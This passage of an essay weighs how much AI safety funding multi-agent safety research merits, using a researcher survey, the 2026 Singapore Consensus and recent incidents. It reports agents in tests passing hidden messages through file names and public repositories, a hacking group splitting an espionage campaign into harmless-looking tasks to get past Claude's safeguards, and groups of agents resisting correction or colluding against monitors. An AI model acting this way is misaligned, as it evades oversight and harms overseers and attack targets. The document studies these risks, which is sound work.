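But only four to seven people answered each multi-agent question. If one of the seven who rated metrics and evaluations had scored both its importance and its tractability one point lower, the area would have fallen from seventh to fourteenth. The researchers also invited mainly people who had written example papers in each area, so many of these ratings probably came from people who work on multi-agent problems.

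But specialists did not always rate their own subjects highly. Three areas in a separate category, "Cooperative AI and mechanism design", ranked 56th, 57th and 64th. One of them, mechanism design and multi-agent communication, had an average importance rating of 2.8, although it overlaps with the area that ranked 16th. Respondents may have thought that studying dangers was more urgent than designing ways to cooperate, or different people may have rated the two categories. Quoting the high rankings as support for cooperative AI as a whole would be misleading.

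The survey is most relevant to the claim about the next dollar, because its tractability question is about what extra money would achieve. The six multi-agent areas have an average promise score of 17.5, compared with 13.3 for the other 70. This suggests that respondents saw somewhat better opportunities in multi-agent research. The ratio of the scores doesn't measure how many times better those opportunities are, because the scale records agreement with a statement rather than the amount of good done.

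The survey also can't supply the weight for the logarithmic model, because the weight would depend on how the researchers divided the field into areas. The six scores add up to about 10 percent of the total for all 76 areas. With a current share of 2 percent, that weight would make an extra dollar for multi-agent safety worth more than five times as much as one spent elsewhere. If the researchers had listed multi-agent safety as one area with the same average score, its weight would have been 1.8 percent, and an extra dollar would have been worth slightly less than elsewhere. The tractability ratings should also already reflect how much money an area has, so using them in the weight would count neglect twice.

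### The Singapore Consensus and recent incidents

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a later attempt to set priorities, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It describes three priorities as critical because of developments over the previous year, and multi-agent safety is not one of them. The three are misuse, the safety of models that anyone can download, and AI systems that resist oversight.

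Multi-agent research appears elsewhere in the report. The priorities for cybersecurity include monitoring groups of agents to detect coordinated misuse, and those for AI agents in the economy include adversarial tests of several agents working together. "Multi-agent stability" is also one of ten principles for managing risks from agents, and Casper and Mindermann note that practices for multi-agent systems are less mature than some others. The report so far supports doing more of this research, but gives no reason to put it ahead of the three critical priorities. It assigns no budget shares, so it can't show whether the right share is 2 percent or 10 percent.

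Recent incidents show that harmful coordination between agents is no longer only a theoretical concern. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes three:

- OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test used file names as a hidden message board while attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue.
- Copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute.
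- A hacking group divided an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude, which bypassed the model's safeguards.

It is less clear how much the interaction added to the danger. Anderson writes that the OpenAI agents probably wouldn't have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, and that OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the tests. In a separate experiment, Anthropic found that coordinated agents discovered about as many software vulnerabilities as agents working alone, after adjusting for the amount of text processed. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which has an interest in showing that multi-agent problems matter.

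In each incident, the agents also worked for a single company, testing body or hacking group. The incidents are good evidence that several agents can cause problems that tests of one agent would miss, but they provide much less evidence about conflicts between agents with different owners, the main subject of the June 2026 funding call.

### Work that neighbouring fields already do

One argument against more funding is that larger fields, such as MARL and economics, already supply much of what multi-agent safety needs. Distributed-systems engineers also have methods for keeping a network running when some machines fail or send false messages.

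In the logarithmic model, useful outside work adds to the field's resources. Suppose multi-agent safety has a weight of 10 percent and gets 2 percent of the safety budget, and neighbouring fields contribute work worth another 8 percent of that budget. An extra dollar is then worth

(0.10 / 0.10) / (0.90 / 0.98) ≈ 1.1

times as much as elsewhere, instead of 5.4 times. Outside research could therefore remove nearly all of the apparent neglect. The advantage would shrink less if other safety topics benefited from outside work too, as research on attacks against AI benefits from ordinary computer security.

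But researchers with other goals may not solve the safety problem. A better method for coordinating agents could also help them collude. Methods from distributed systems may not transfer either, since many of them work only if fewer than a third of the machines misbehave. Anderson warns that copies of one AI model may all go wrong together, for example because they read the same misleading text in a shared environment. The case for counting outside work is strongest where someone has adapted a result to AI agents and tested it. Where no one has, doing so may be a good use of safety money.

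### What companies will solve for themselves

AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make their own teams of agents work well, because a customer who pays for ten coding agents will complain if they overwrite one another's work. But according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, the funders of the June 2026 call expect other problems to "fall through the gaps", especially as agents from different owners begin to share digital infrastructure.

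A company suffers much of the harm when its own agents get in each other's way, but when two companies' agents together destabilise a market, most of the harm may fall on other people. Critch argued in 2020 that harms with several causes would get too little attention because it is easier for legal systems to define and punish a harm when one party is responsible. This is consistent with Delaney and colleagues' forecast that companies' incentives would be weak.

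Neither side is completely right. The OpenAI incident shows that a leading company had not solved coordination even among its own agents. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction made them more willing to defer to their peers, so commercial work on teams of agents may have contributed to the problem. But companies that run marketplaces or payment systems have a reason to police agents from different owners, because customers will leave if fraud becomes common. Extra funding is easiest to justify where no single company controls the shared system or loses much when it fails.

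### Whether single-agent alignment must come first

It may make sense to solve single-agent alignment first, because several agents that each ignore their owner's wishes are unlikely to be safe together. In the comments on Critch's post, Paul Christiano argued that firms and governments could use the same alignment techniques as individuals, and that better control over what AI systems try to do would directly reduce the risk of their doing things nobody wants. Another commenter suggested that some multi-principal tools might require single-agent alignment. For example, an AI that helps two people write a fair contract must first be able to do what a person wants.

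The logarithmic model doesn't hold under this kind of dependence because it treats the two fields as separate. As a rough correction, suppose that multi-agent research is useful only if single-agent alignment succeeds, and that the chance of success is 50%. An extra dollar for multi-agent safety is then worth half as much, so an advantage of 5.4 falls to 2.7. The advantage would shrink further because single-agent work would become more valuable by raising the chance that multi-agent research is useful.

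The main reply is that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of AI agents can resist correction even if each member would accept it. The espionage campaign is a practical example, since no copy of Claude needed to recognise or intend the whole attack. Some multi-agent research is therefore useful whether or not single-agent alignment succeeds. Single-agent alignment can also depend on multi-agent research, because some plans for supervising AI use several models to check one another, and those plans would fail if the models colluded.

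Critch went further, replying to Christiano that giving everyone a more capable, loyal AI system would not automatically make society safer. In Critch's view, systems also need to fit into society, for instance by letting outsiders see that they are fair. Otherwise, disputes over what they do could add to political instability. Critch also argued that progress on alignment would speed up the release of powerful systems and leave less time to agree on international rules.

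Multi-agent research may need to start early even if single-agent alignment is the harder problem. Critch expects governments to have trouble requiring a safeguard until researchers have shown that it is feasible. If that research takes ten years and doesn't start until single-agent alignment is solved, the safeguards could arrive long after the agents do. But early work might become obsolete as AI systems change, which is a reason to prefer problems that will probably last, such as how an agent can make a commitment that others can verify.

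Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, replied to Critch that the right priority depends on how quickly each kind of alignment would progress by default, how hard each one is, how much one relies on the other, and how bad the future would be if AI obeyed only a small group of people. Kosoy was not convinced that aligning AI with society as a whole should be the main focus. That doubt is about where most of the effort should go, so someone who shares it could still think that multi-agent safety merits 5 percent of the budget instead of 2.
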